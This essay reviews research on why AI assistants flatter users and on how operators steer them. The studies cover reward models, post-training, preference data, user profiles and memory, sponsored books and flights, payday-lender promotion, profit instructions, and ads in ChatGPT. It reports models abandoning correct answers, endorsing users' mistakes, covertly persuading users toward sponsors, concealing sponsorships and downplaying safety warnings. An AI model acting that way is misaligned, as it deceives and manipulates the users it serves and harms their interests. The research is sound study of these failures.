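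Average rewards can be misleading because exponentiation gives great weight to the few highest-scoring responses. Suppose every correction scores 0, while 90% of agreeing responses score −0.5 and the other 10%, which are unusually charming, score 3. Agreement then averages −0.15, lower than correction. At a pressure of 0.1, agreement's share of responses falls from 30% to 29.8%, but at a pressure of 1 it rises to 52%. A developer who checks only the average reward, or tests only light optimization, could miss this increase.

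Shapira and colleagues also asked which rater preferences lead the reward to favor agreement. The size of the majority in each comparison matters, not just how many comparisons favor agreement over correction. If 55% of raters prefer the agreeing response in nine comparisons and only 5% do in a tenth, the average log-odds are slightly negative, and the learned reward will on average favor correction. This assumes that the Bradley–Terry model fits the raters' choices and that there is plenty of data.

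A bias toward agreement need not favor either side of a debate. Raters could reward answers that tell supporters of a policy they are right, and also answers that tell opponents they are right. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but have not tested, that the bias is worst when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, since that person may hold the mistaken belief in the prompt.

They tested how often real reward models score agreement above correction. For each of a set of questions on which the user stated a mistaken belief, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses and scored them all with public reward models. Agreement had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. As N grew, best-of-N sampling made agreement more common on those questions and rarer on the rest, as the theory predicts.

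### Correcting the reward

If the reward favors agreement, a developer can subtract a penalty λ from responses that agree with a false claim. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that keeps optimization from making agreement more common than it was before:

$$\lambda=\max\Big(0,\ \frac{1}{k}\ln\frac{m_1}{m_0}\Big)$$

In the example where agreement earned an extra unit, m₁/m₀ is e and the pressure is 1, so the penalty is one unit and the share returns to 30%. If correction earned the extra unit, the penalty is zero and the share still falls to 14%. Of all the ways to stop the increase, this penalty keeps the model closest, in Kullback–Leibler divergence, to the one the developer would have trained without it. The penalty changes the balance between agreement and correction, but the reward still determines which agreeing response is best.

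The penalty does not reduce sycophancy below its starting level, so the 30% would remain. It also requires software that can recognize both a false claim and an endorsement of it. That is feasible for a quiz but much harder for the café plan, which the assistant might endorse just by offering to help with the menu. If the software misses some forms of agreement, training may teach the model to use them. Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would also take a lot of computation, so a developer would probably use a single average value. Shapira and colleagues didn't train a model with their correction, though they cite earlier work in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling.

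### Firmness and influence

Shapira and colleagues start from a model that already agrees some of the time, so their theorem cannot explain where that agreement came from. Yao and colleagues looked for the origin by testing 13 checkpoints from five families of open models: OLMo 2, Llama 3.1, Tülu 3, Qwen2.5 and Mistral. Each family had a base model and at least one post-trained version, but Tülu 3 and Llama 3.1 share a base model, so there were four base models in all. For OLMo 2 and Tülu 3, they could also test the checkpoints after supervised fine-tuning and after preference optimization.

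Their main idea is that a change of answer depends on two things, how strongly the suggestion influences the model and how firmly the model held its answer before. They gave the models multiple-choice questions and read off the probability of each option, first without a suggestion and then with one. Firmness is the lead of the model's own answer a over the suggested answer x, and the push is how much of that lead the suggestion removes:

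$$\text{firmness}=\ln\frac{p(a)}{p(x)},\qquad \text{push}=\ln\frac{p(a)}{p(x)}-\ln\frac{p(a\mid s)}{p(x\mid s)}$$

Here s is the suggestion. The model can switch to x only if the push is at least as large as the lead.

Suppose one model gives the right answer a probability of 60% and a particular wrong answer 20%, a lead of 1.1 in log-odds. Another gives them 98% and 1%, a lead of 4.6. If the user suggests the wrong answer and the push toward it is 2 for both models, only the first changes its answer. A test that counted only changed answers would rate the second model as less sycophantic, though the user's opinion influenced both equally. The second model would also be harder to talk out of a mistake.

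Post-training made the real models firmer. It multiplied the typical lead by two to twenty, while accuracy on three of the four question sets changed by only a few points. The firmer models changed their answers less often when the suggestion came before the question, but the suggestions influenced them no less.

The influence was already present in every base model. Yao and colleagues varied who made the suggestion, including the user, a professor in the field, and a stranger who "gets these things wrong almost every time". They made ten comparisons, such as whether the professor had more influence than the unreliable stranger, in each base model and the released model built from it. The two models gave the same result in 196 of 200 cases. Post-training mostly changed the size of the differences. It clearly increased the extra influence of the professor and the user in OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and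 Mistral, but left it roughly unchanged in the Llama family.

Not all of this influence is deference. The sentence "One of the listed options is B" doesn't indicate which answer is correct, yet it had between half and all of the effect of the professor's statement. It is also reasonable for a model to give weight to a professor's opinion, since professors are usually right about their subject. The harm comes when the model gives a claim more weight than its source deserves.

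The pattern across training was different for objections raised in conversation. After the model answered, the user replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", without offering a reason or an alternative. The base models mostly kept their correct answers. When Yao and colleagues compared answers held equally firmly, every post-trained checkpoint gave up more correct answers than its base model did. The released models gave up more than half of the answers they held least firmly, and still gave up between 6% and 52% of the firmest fifth.

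Excessive agreement was already present after supervised fine-tuning, before any preference optimization. In the Tülu 3 family, it was most frequent at that stage, and preference optimization then reduced it. In the OLMo 2 family, it got worse at every stage.

The models gave way even more when the user named another answer. Post-trained models adopted the user's answer on 12–52% of the questions they knew when "I think the answer is B" came before the question, and on 61–100% when it came as a reply. OLMo 2 gave up all of its firmest answers. Yao and colleagues call this compliance, because a model that was weighing evidence would give up a weakly held answer more readily than a strong one. But post-training doesn't always have this effect, since the released Qwen2.5 kept about three quarters of its firmest answers, more than its base model did. Base models can also give way, as Llama 3.1's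 did on about half its answers when the user named an alternative.

Yao and colleagues checked that chat formatting did not cause these behaviors. They also tested models of up to 72 billion parameters and found that the larger base models were only slightly firmer and were still influenced by suggestions. But the evidence on conversations comes from models of 7 or 8 billion parameters and covers a single objection, and OLMo 2's base model had to be excluded because it stopped answering with a letter. Multiple-choice questions also leave out reasoning, praise and advice, so the study can't explain why a model called a café plan well thought out. Nor can it identify which of the many components of post-training makes a model give way.

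Yao and colleagues think the earlier findings differ because Perez and Wei tested claims in the prompt, while others tested objections in conversation. This explanation fits those studies better than it fits the results of Gupta and colleagues, who also put their cues in the prompt. If base models are less firm, they should change their answers more often, but Gupta and colleagues found that they hardly ever did, even though both teams tested the same four base models. This may be because Gupta and colleagues reported counts rather than rates, and a base model that gave few right answers in their format had few that could become wrong.

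### Sycophancy from neutral examples

The preference stage made OLMo 2 more likely to give way and Tülu 3 less likely. An experiment with a newer model, OLMo 3, helps explain how the same method can have opposite effects. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) asked OLMo 3 checkpoints 1,000 questions that every checkpoint could answer, then objected in eleven ways. The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time after supervised fine-tuning and 32% of the time after direct preference optimization.

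Yet the preference data contained no examples of a model giving way to a user's objection. Blank and colleagues found only 11 conversations (0.004%) in which a user corrected a fact, and the user was typically asking for an update the assistant should have made. Human raters did not choose the responses. For about half the data, the developers labeled responses from a large model, Qwen3-32B, as better and those from a tiny one, Qwen3-0.6B, as worse. The large model happened to give way to objections 22.5 times as often as the tiny one, and OLMo 3 apparently learned this tendency from responses on unrelated subjects.

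To check this, Blank and colleagues trained on that half of the data alone, once with the original labels and once with the labels swapped. The prompts, responses and form of the objective were identical, so the comparison isolates the effect of the labels. The model gave way 35% of the time with the original labels and 0.6% with the swapped labels. Swapping the labels is not a remedy, however, because it teaches the model to prefer the answers of a much weaker model.

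Blank and colleagues then repeated the experiment with Tülu 3. Its official preference data had slightly reduced the problem, but when they replaced the responses with ones from the same two Qwen models, the rate more than doubled. For this kind of sycophancy, the choice of data matters more than whether a developer uses preference optimization. The result also weakens the older explanation, because a model can learn to give way even if no rater rewarded it for doing so.

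### Three pressures, measured with one grader

Sycophancy is easier to measure on multiple-choice tests because the right answer is known. Elsewhere, agreement is often appropriate, so a test that counts all agreement as sycophancy will exaggerate the problem. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore built an automatic grader that first checks whether the user's claim deserves agreement. It matched the majority of human judges on 92% of 299 examples. The team, most of whom work at Meta, used the grader to study preference data, automated judges and personalization.

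They began with three sets of human preferences. HH-RLHF, which Sharma and colleagues had also used, comes from paid raters acting as users. In Chatbot Arena, members of the public compare responses to their own questions. Community Alignment comes from raters in five countries, and its designers wanted to capture differences in values. The table shows how often the preferred response was more or less agreeable than the rejected one.

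| Dataset | More agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 1.5 |

The preference for agreement was modest, and much of it was harmless. For example, when users made valid factual claims, the gap in favor of agreement was over 14 points in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. When users made invalid claims about morals or personal relationships, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena but 3.4 in HH-RLHF, and raters for Community Alignment slightly preferred the less agreeable response. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the evidence that people generally prefer flattery is weak.

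That may be right about the raters, but a weak preference in the data can still have a strong effect on a model. The more agreeable response won 59% of the comparisons in HH-RLHF, excluding ties. If a reward model learned exactly that preference, optimization at a pressure of 4 would take a model from giving the more agreeable response half the time to giving it about 80% of the time. A reward model might also learn to favor agreement in general from examples in which agreement was good for a particular reason. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train any models on the three datasets, so they can't say how large either effect would be.

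They did train models against automated judges. From a list of 3,602 values, they picked 20 that seemed likely to make a judge favor sycophancy, such as supportiveness and social harmony, and had Claude Opus write a grading rubric for each. The instructions didn't mention sycophancy, but the rubric for social harmony still rewarded responses that avoid contentious corrections "even when the user is factually wrong". For each value, they also wrote a second rubric that favored its opposite. They then used reinforcement learning to train a separate copy of a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, on each rubric.

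After 1,000 steps, the models trained to show the chosen values agreed inappropriately on 39.88% of test messages, compared with 36.93% for those trained on the opposite rubrics. This difference of 2.95 points had grown steadily from 0.34 points at step 10, so longer training might have widened it further. The difference was positive for all 20 chosen values, while for 20 values picked at random, the differences went in both directions. But a model trained with a neutral judge agreed inappropriately on 37.89% of messages, so the chosen values added only about two points to ordinary training.

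The last experiment changed the information the model had about the user without changing its weights. Bhattacharjee and colleagues sent 3,298 test messages to 14 models from five companies, with and without a one-paragraph profile of the message's fictional author. Placing a matching profile directly before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points on average. The rate rose in all 14 models, by between 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini.

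A profile of a different person had little effect on inappropriate agreement, and a long exchange about science and mathematics slightly reduced it. A long conversation with personal content raised it by about two points, even when the conversation was with someone else. The matching profile also had less effect when a long conversation separated it from the message. Operators who want personalization with less sycophancy can therefore vary where they put the profile and when they leave it out.

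### Why the figures are not shares of one total

The 10.6, 2.95 and 6.97 point figures measure different things, so they can't be used to rank raters, automated judges and personalization as causes of sycophancy. The 10.6 points describe which responses people chose in one dataset, often for good reasons, and don't measure a change in any model's behavior. The 2.95 points are the difference between two opposite sets of rubrics in one small model after a fixed amount of training, for values that the researchers had selected to produce an effect. The 6.97 points are an average over 14 large models that had already been through post-training.

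Even the 2.95 and 6.97 figures, which use the same measure, come from different models with different starting points. Comparing them would require running each of the models trained on opposite rubrics with and without a profile. Even then, excessive agreement could be divided into definite shares for training and deployment only if the profile had the same effect on both kinds of model, which seems unlikely given how much its effect varied among the 14 models. Part of that variation may come from their starting rates, which ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%, but the average of 6.97 would still depend on which models were included. Adding GPT-4o Mini's relatives would probably raise it, and adding more models like Claude Opus 4.6 would lower it.

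### Memory and past conversations

Invented profiles allow controlled experiments, but they may be tidier than what a product learns about a real person. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) collected two weeks of real use from 38 American students, who sent an average of 90 messages each to an assistant running GPT-4.1 Mini. The researchers then gave five models ten personal dilemmas based on posts to a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had decided that the poster behaved badly in all ten cases. A response counted as sycophantic only if it gave no hint that the user had done anything wrong.

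Each model answered under three conditions: with no context, with a student's past conversations, and with a memory profile that a model had distilled from those conversations. The changes are in percentage points.

| Model | Sycophantic without context | Change with past conversations | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
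| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | no significant change |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | no significant change | no significant change |

For three of the models, a short profile had a much larger effect than the conversations it came from. Only the profile came with an instruction to personalize the response, and Jain and colleagues suspect that this instruction mattered more than the information. Consistent with this, how well a model understood a student's personality made no significant difference, and three models became more sycophantic even after long conversations that had nothing to do with the student. So the effect of "memory" here may partly come from a system prompt that tells the model to personalize its responses.

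The results for political slant were different. Jain and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 Mini to explain policies, and the students rated how closely each explanation reflected their own views. Past conversations had no significant effect on average, but when a model could infer a student's politics very accurately from them, its explanations moved toward those views by a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale. Here the information about the user mattered, because a model can't lean toward a user's politics without some way to infer them.

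The increases of up to 45 points are far larger than the 6.97 that Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured, but all of the dilemmas were about personal conduct, with the user in the wrong. Neither team could test the memory features of commercial products directly. GPT-5.1's result is encouraging because it shows that a model can have a profile of the user without becoming more sycophantic. But even without a profile, GPT-5.1 was sycophantic in 41% of its answers, so switching off its memory would not have solved the problem.

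### Which form belongs to which stage

Each form of sycophancy has its own history, and the evidence is better for some than for others.

| Form | Where it begins | What makes it better or worse |
|---|---|---|
| Following a claim that comes with the question | Pretraining | Post-training, which strengthens the influence of claims in some families and makes answers firmer in all |
| Dropping a correct answer when the user objects | Mostly post-training, often already in supervised fine-tuning | The choice of preference data, which can increase or reduce it |
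| Approving of the user's conduct or plans | Not settled; post-trained models do it without any personal context | Some raters and judges reward it, and a profile or memory raises it in most models |
| Slanting explanations toward the user's politics | Deployment, when it gives the model enough to infer the user's views | How accurately the model infers them |

Knowing which stage causes excessive agreement doesn't tell a developer where to fix it. The tendency to give weight to claims in the prompt comes from pretraining, but removing it there would be a mistake because an assistant needs it to use a document or accept a valid correction. Fine-tuning like that of Wei and colleagues can instead teach a model to disregard the user's opinion on questions it can already answer correctly. If a model gives in to objections during a conversation, the developer can check the models that supply its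 preference data, since Blank and colleagues couldn't remove the effect by filtering out individual examples without losing a large part of the data.

Excessive approval of users' plans comes from both training and deployment, at least in the models where a profile makes it worse. The developer can train on rubrics that reward warranted criticism, and the operator can withhold the profile when a user asks for an evaluation. The café owner can run a small version of the test himself by sending the same message in a new conversation with memory switched off. If the new reply includes a question about who will be on the street after six, the stored note about how badly he took earlier criticism probably made a difference. If the new reply also praises the plan, he has ruled out very little, because the model may praise most plans even without any information about him.

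## Advertising and other instructions from the operator

A stored note can make an assistant more flattering without anyone planning it, but an operator can also slant the assistant's advice on purpose because a third party is paying. Steering users toward a sponsor looks like the clearest candidate for a deployment harm, because the sponsors' names are in the system prompt, the operator can replace them quickly, and the weights are the same whoever pays. It passes the counterfactual test, however, only if changing the model makes little difference to the steering.

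### An experiment with sponsored books

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books to choose one from a catalog of 5,495. Participants expected to receive the book they chose. The researchers' software randomly marked as sponsored a fifth of the books each person saw, so someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

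One group used an ordinary search page with the sponsored books at the top. The other four groups talked to an assistant running on one of five models: Qwen3 235B, DeepSeek v3.2, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro or Claude Opus 4.5. For the neutral group, the assistant listed sponsored books first but gave every book its original catalog description. The next group's assistant kept the same interface and order, but had instructions to persuade people to choose the sponsored books. Another group used this persuasive assistant but also saw a warning and "Sponsored" labels. The last group's assistant had instructions to persuade people without letting them notice.

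| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Noticed any bias | Kept the book rather than take $1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 12% | 33% |
| Chat, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 11% | 30% |
| Chat, told to persuade | 61.2% | 22% | 38% |
| Chat, told to persuade, with warning and labels | 55.5% | 40% | 39% |
| Chat, told to persuade and conceal it | 40.7% | 15% | 38% |

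Replacing the search page with a neutral assistant added 4.4 points, which could easily be chance. Telling the assistant to persuade added another 34.4 points. Both chat groups had the same models, interface and order of books, so this second increase came from the instruction rather than the chat format.

The instruction raised sponsored choices in all five models, by 19 points with GPT-5.2 and by 30 to 43 points with each of the others. Salvi and colleagues found no statistically significant differences between models under the same instruction, but with about 80 people per model in each group, they could have missed a gap of 20 points. On this evidence, steering is about as close to a pure deployment harm as any harm in the research on assistants.

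The models rarely made false claims. They praised the sponsored books, connected them to the reader's stated tastes and described them at greater length. They added caveats to the other books or dismissed them in a flat phrase. People were most likely to choose a sponsored book in conversations where the model had talked down the alternatives, but this is only a correlation because the models chose their own tactics.

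Labels helped much less than one might hope. They lowered sponsored choices by 5.7 points, a difference that was not statistically significant, and most people who saw them still reported no bias. Salvi and colleagues suspect that readers registered the label on a book without applying it to the assistant's arguments. Concealment cost the sponsors about 20 points, because a model that has to be subtle holds back, but it still left sponsored choices 14 points above the neutral assistant's. (The label and concealment groups took part about two weeks after the others, so comparisons with them are slightly less secure.)

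How much this harmed anyone is less clear. Readers whom the assistant had tried to persuade kept their books about as often as other readers and were about as confident in their choice. Sponsorship was random, so the sponsored books were on average as good as the rest, and nobody paid extra for one. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share of people keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the persuasion groups and by 1 point in the search group. A real operator would promote whatever pays best, which may be a worse or more expensive product.

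### When the sponsored product costs twice as much

In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 23 models the role of a flight-booking assistant whose operator earned commission from certain airlines. The system prompt encouraged the models to favor those airlines but did not order them to. Each model then had to recommend either a sponsored flight or a similar one at roughly half the price. Eighteen of the 23 recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time.

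To find out what the models were responding to, Wu and colleagues varied the user's wealth and the airline's commission, and fitted this formula to each model's choices:

$$P(\text{sponsored})=\sigma\Big(\alpha+\beta\,\frac{c_n-c_s}{w}+\gamma\,r\,c_s\Big)$$

Here c_s is the price of the sponsored flight, c_n the price of the other flight, w the user's wealth and r the commission rate. α is the model's baseline tendency to favor the sponsor, β the weight it gives to the user's money and γ the weight it gives to the operator's income. If the flights cost $1,300 and $600, the extra $700 is 14% of a user's wealth if they have $5,000, but only 0.35% if they have $200,000. A model that gives weight to the user's money will therefore recommend the sponsored flight more often to richer users. Most models did this, and far fewer responded consistently to the commission.

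Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, found the same pattern when they repeated this part of the study with GPT-3.5 Turbo. Raising the commission from 1% to 20% changed the rate of sponsored recommendations by no more than 7 points, while raising the user's wealth from $500 to $200,000 changed it by about 80 points. The model was following a hint about which airlines to favor, with some regard for what the user could afford, rather than working out how to earn the most for its operator. Wealthy users still gained nothing from being steered to a flight that cost twice as much for the same trip.

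The replication covered ten open models and two from OpenAI. The open models recommended the sponsored flight 47% of the time on average, with individual rates from 17% to 81%. These figures depend heavily on which model classifies the replies. When Maier and colleagues had three models classify the same replies, the averages were 47%, 65% and 71%. The broad finding that many models favor the sponsor is much more reliable than any exact rate.

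### What a user can ask for

Maier and colleagues also tried adding different sentences to the user's message. The most effective was a request to put every flight in a neutral comparison table and then pick the cheapest acceptable one. It cut the rate of sponsored recommendations from 46.9% to 1.0% in the open models and from 53% to zero in the two OpenAI models. Telling the assistant to ignore any instruction to favor sponsors reduced the rate in the open models to 3.7%. Asking it to act as an independent travel adviser reduced the rate only to 20.1% and made almost no difference in some models.

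The paper's title overstates the table's effect. The most effective sentence also told the assistant to choose the cheapest acceptable flight, and a similar request without a table did nearly as well, at 2.4%. The experiment therefore shows that users who know what they want can get it by saying so, at least when the operator has only hinted at its preference. A firmer instruction from the operator might be harder to override. Someone choosing a novel or a business adviser also has no criterion as simple as price to give the assistant.

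The operator's best effort, a system prompt telling the model to serve only the customer, lowered GPT-4o's rate from 45% to 26%. The user's one-sentence request for a table and the cheapest flight lowered it to zero. So users can sometimes fix a harm that starts with the operator, but that doesn't make them responsible for it, since most travelers have no reason to suspect that they need to add such a request.

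### Differences between models

If the instruction were the whole cause, every model would respond to it in much the same way. Under the mild hint that Wu and colleagues used, the models differed enormously:

| Behavior | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.1 | Grok 4.1 Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends the sponsored flight at nearly twice the price | 28% | 50% | 83% |
| Hides the sponsorship after bringing up a sponsored alternative | 98% | 89% | about 37% |
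| Advertises a study service after solving the user's math problem | 25% | 0% | 47% |
| Suggests a payday lender to someone in financial trouble | 0–1% | 71% | over 60% |

The last row is the best evidence that training can limit the damage. Payday lenders offer short-term loans at very high cost, often to people who then can't get out of debt. Of ten models instructed to promote such lenders, nine did so in more than 60% of their replies, while Claude Opus 4.5 almost never did. In the replication, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mentioned a payday lender in all 200 trials, and the open models did so in 958 of 1,000. Maier and colleagues counted these replies by searching for lenders' names and phrases such as "payday loan", so a reply that warned against the loan would count as promotion. They found this rare in a check of 30 replies, but a sample that small can't rule out an error of several percent.

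However, the instruction told the model to promote the lenders when this was "necessary for the user's benefit", so a model that never recommends a payday loan arguably follows it perfectly. Claude may have differed from the other models in its judgment of what benefits a person in debt, rather than in its willingness to disobey.

A model that resists one kind of steering may still give in to another. Claude Opus 4.5 was the least likely of the three to push the expensive flight, but when it mentioned a sponsored alternative, it almost always left out the sponsorship. Wu and colleagues note that such omissions could break American rules against deceptive advertising. Grok pushed the sponsored flight hardest but was the most open about the sponsorship.

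The same model can behave very differently under a stronger instruction. When Salvi and colleagues told Claude Opus 4.5 to persuade readers, 68% of them chose a sponsored book. The two figures for Claude measure different things, since one counts the model's recommendations and the other counts people's choices. The contrast still makes sense, because a free novel does little harm and the persuasion experiment gave the model an order instead of a hint.

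Even an instruction to put the customer first had different effects in different models. When Wu and colleagues told the models to act only in the customer's interest, most recommended the sponsored flight less often, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini mostly recommended it more often, in many cases over 90% of the time. An operator could therefore make the problem worse with a well-meaning system prompt, and would find out only by testing that model.

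### An ordinary instruction to make money

An operator's instructions can distort advice even when nobody is selling anything. *The Profit Alignment Problem* (So, 2026) tested eight models as document reviewers for a fictional manufacturer. Each document contained a warning sign and a reassuring explanation from a member of staff. In one, workplace accidents had risen from one to two to four over three quarters, but the safety coordinator noted that they were still below the threshold for reporting to the regulator. The cases were deliberately borderline because every model escalated obvious dangers whatever its instructions.

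Every model reviewed the documents both with and without a paragraph that began, "Your primary objective is to maximize Meridian's profitability". The paragraph contained equal warnings against raising routine matters and against missing serious ones. In an experiment of 3,600 trials, adding the paragraph increased the share of reports dismissing the risk by 6.8 percentage points. The share that recommended telling the board fell from 74.4% to 60.5%.

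The models mentioned the risk in more than 99% of their written reasoning, with or without the profit instruction. They used financial arguments to dismiss it in 24% of their reasoning without the instruction and 36% with it. With the instruction, they also rated the risk in the same document as less severe.

In So's view, the effect depends on the direction of the objective, because an instruction to prioritize safety left the rate of dismissals almost unchanged. But the effect may not be specific to profit. In a follow-up with four models, "maximize profitability" raised dismissals by 8.3 points, "maximize efficiency" by 9.7, and an appeal to sound business judgment by 7.2. The word "business" or a general call for good management may be enough to make a model treat a warning as a cost.

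Here too, the effect depended on the model. It exceeded 15 points in o4-mini and Grok 3 Mini and was close to zero in Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3. The resistant models came from three companies, so such robustness is evidently achievable, but the comparison can't show which part of their training produced it.

### How well the classification holds up

When an operator directly orders a model to persuade users, the resulting steering is almost entirely a deployment harm. A hint about sponsors or a line about profit has a large effect on some models and almost none on others, so the resulting harm comes from both the instruction, which triggers it, and training, which determines how far the model complies.

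Training also contributes by teaching the model to follow operators' instructions. The same training that lets an airline limit its assistant to discussing flights also lets a booking site make its assistant push expensive ones. A developer can't remove all of this training without making the model useless to honest operators. But the result for payday loans suggests that a developer can train the model to make exceptions for instructions that would hurt the user.

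Responsibility is easier to assign here than it is for flattery. An operator that tells its assistant to favor sponsors and collects the commission knows what it is doing, whether or not a better model would have refused. Wu and colleagues therefore want to hold websites accountable as well as model developers. They cite Air Canada, which had to honor a refund policy that its chatbot had invented. The case is harder when an operator asks for profit and the assistant suppresses a safety warning, since the operator never asked for that.

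### Advertising in ChatGPT

ChatGPT's own advertising works differently from these experiments. In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would test ads at the bottom of answers for Americans using the free version or Go, an $8-a-month subscription, according to Fortune's *OpenAI to begin putting ads in ChatGPT* (2026). By late August the ads were earning money at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). In October OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reported a total of 89 countries, more than 100,000 advertisers and 1.2 billion weekly ChatGPT users.

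OpenAI labels the ads in ChatGPT, keeps them separate from the answers, and states that advertising does not influence those answers. It also tries to keep ads out of conversations where the user is emotionally vulnerable, according to *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026), a summary of an OpenAI announcement. The choice of ads does depend on the conversation, however. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) describes a custom language model that infers what the user wants over several messages, runs auctions among advertisers and places the ads.

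If this is how the system works, the café owner might see an ad for espresso machines below the assistant's opinion of his plan, but the opinion would be the same without the ad. In the book experiment, the sponsor influenced what the assistant itself said. The condition most like ChatGPT's ads was neutral placement, which had little effect, though an ad matched to the conversation may well sell more than the placement of a randomly chosen book.

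Outsiders can check only part of OpenAI's account. *Ads for Agents* (Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues, 2026) identifies one audit of ads in a working chatbot, which found that ChatGPT's ads appear below the response and separate from its text. Testing whether advertisers influence the answer would require asking the same model the same questions with and without the advertising business, which only OpenAI can do. Comparing the free version with an ad-free subscription is a poor substitute, because the two may run different models.

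Lower-income ChatGPT users were more likely to see ads, according to Communicate Online's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them*. Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa (2026) examine who sees ads on the free and low-cost tiers in *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT*, a Brookings Institution analysis. They had worked with Ro Encarnación on an audit that used 91 simulated accounts.

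Ads beside an answer are already getting harder to distinguish from influence inside it. In September OpenAI began testing Sponsored Agents, which let people talk to a business's own agent after clicking on its ad (OpenAI, *Reimagining advertising with AI*). This resembles the labeled persuasion in the book experiment, where 55.5% of people still chose a sponsored product. But people who click on an ad have chosen to talk to a seller, whereas people in the experiment were consulting what looked like a general adviser. Google can also place ads within its AI-written search summaries, as well as above and below them, according to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026), a survey of the field.

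Paid content can also enter an answer without the operator arranging it. Assistants increasingly call outside tools, such as a shop's product search, and some tools return ads along with their results. The model then decides what to pass on to the user. Pouryousef and colleagues examined 101,363 openly accessible tool servers and found evidence of advertising on only 0.57% of them. But just 9.3% of the 6,499 ads they collected carried an explicit sponsored label, so for most of these ads an assistant would have no such label to pass on.

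### Arguments for and against ads

The main argument for advertising is that it pays for free access. Running these models is expensive, and OpenAI presents ads as one way to keep a free version available to more than a billion people. Without ads, some users would have to pay, accept a weaker model or stop using the assistant. OpenAI also argues that ads help people find products they would have missed, which is plausible when someone has just described exactly what he needs. Forrester's *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT* found that most members of a consumer panel were willing to accept ads in return for free access, though they disliked ads that blur the line between information and promotion.

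Search Engine World's *OpenAI Starts Showing Ads in ChatGPT, a New Frontier for Paid Search* reports that Anthropic has kept its own assistant free of ads and presents this as a matter of trust and integrity. The company ran Super Bowl commercials on the subject. Anthropic competes with OpenAI, so it gains if people come to distrust ads in chatbots. Keeping its own product ad-free also doesn't stop other companies from using the underlying model to sell things, as Claude's success at recommending sponsored books shows.

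The more worrying argument is that advertising changes a company over time. *Advertising Will Change AI*, an essay by dfewer published by the Canadian public-interest clinic CIPPIC, points out that advertisers are a second group of customers, with more money than the users. It predicts that developers will stop improving the tool for users and instead try to shape users to suit advertisers. Labeling ads and putting them in separate boxes would not prevent this, because it would happen through training, for instance if a company rewarded its model for keeping people in conversation. So far this is a prediction about incentives, and the current placement of ads neither confirms nor refutes it.

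### Eight weeks of political persuasion

A single shopping session can nearly triple the choice of sponsored books, but months of covert persuasion had little effect on people's politics in an experiment by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot and gave registered voters four weeks to get used to it. They then randomly assigned 3,160 of the voters to three groups for another eight weeks.

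One group kept an ordinary assistant. The second group had an assistant that quietly argued against the user's existing view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. The third group kept the ordinary assistant, then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income in the final survey.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. For a proposal of $1,500 a month, these effects correspond to support changing by about 1 and 21 percentage points. The 1-point estimate is too imprecise to distinguish from zero, though a real shift of that size could decide a close vote if the persuasion reached enough people.

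Much of the explanation is that basic income rarely came up. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had encountered any mention of it. Velez and colleagues then added economic news stories and suggested conversation topics to the interface for all three groups, and that share rose to 60% by the end.

Lack of exposure can't be the whole explanation, however. If the instruction affected only the 60% who encountered a mention, the average effect on them was

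$$\frac{0.034}{0.60}\approx 0.057$$

standard deviations, still less than a sixth of the effect of the open conversation. The assistant raised basic income only in passing, at most once in a relevant session, and a passing remark is a weak form of persuasion. In a separate test, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with an assistant that had a similar instruction to present it favorably. This moved attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations, several times more than the covert campaign, presumably because the conversation was actually about the subject.

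Shopping suits a persuasive assistant better than the covert political campaign did, because the user raises the subject, wants a recommendation and decides within minutes. Choosing an unfamiliar novel also doesn't require the user to give up an existing opinion. The two experiments measure different outcomes, so their effects can't be compared directly, but both suggest that an operator's instruction influences users most when it concerns something they came to ask about. The café owner brought up his café in his first message, so an assistant working for an equipment seller would not have had to wait for a chance to mention its products.

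## Attachment, dependence and lost skills: the part played by interface design

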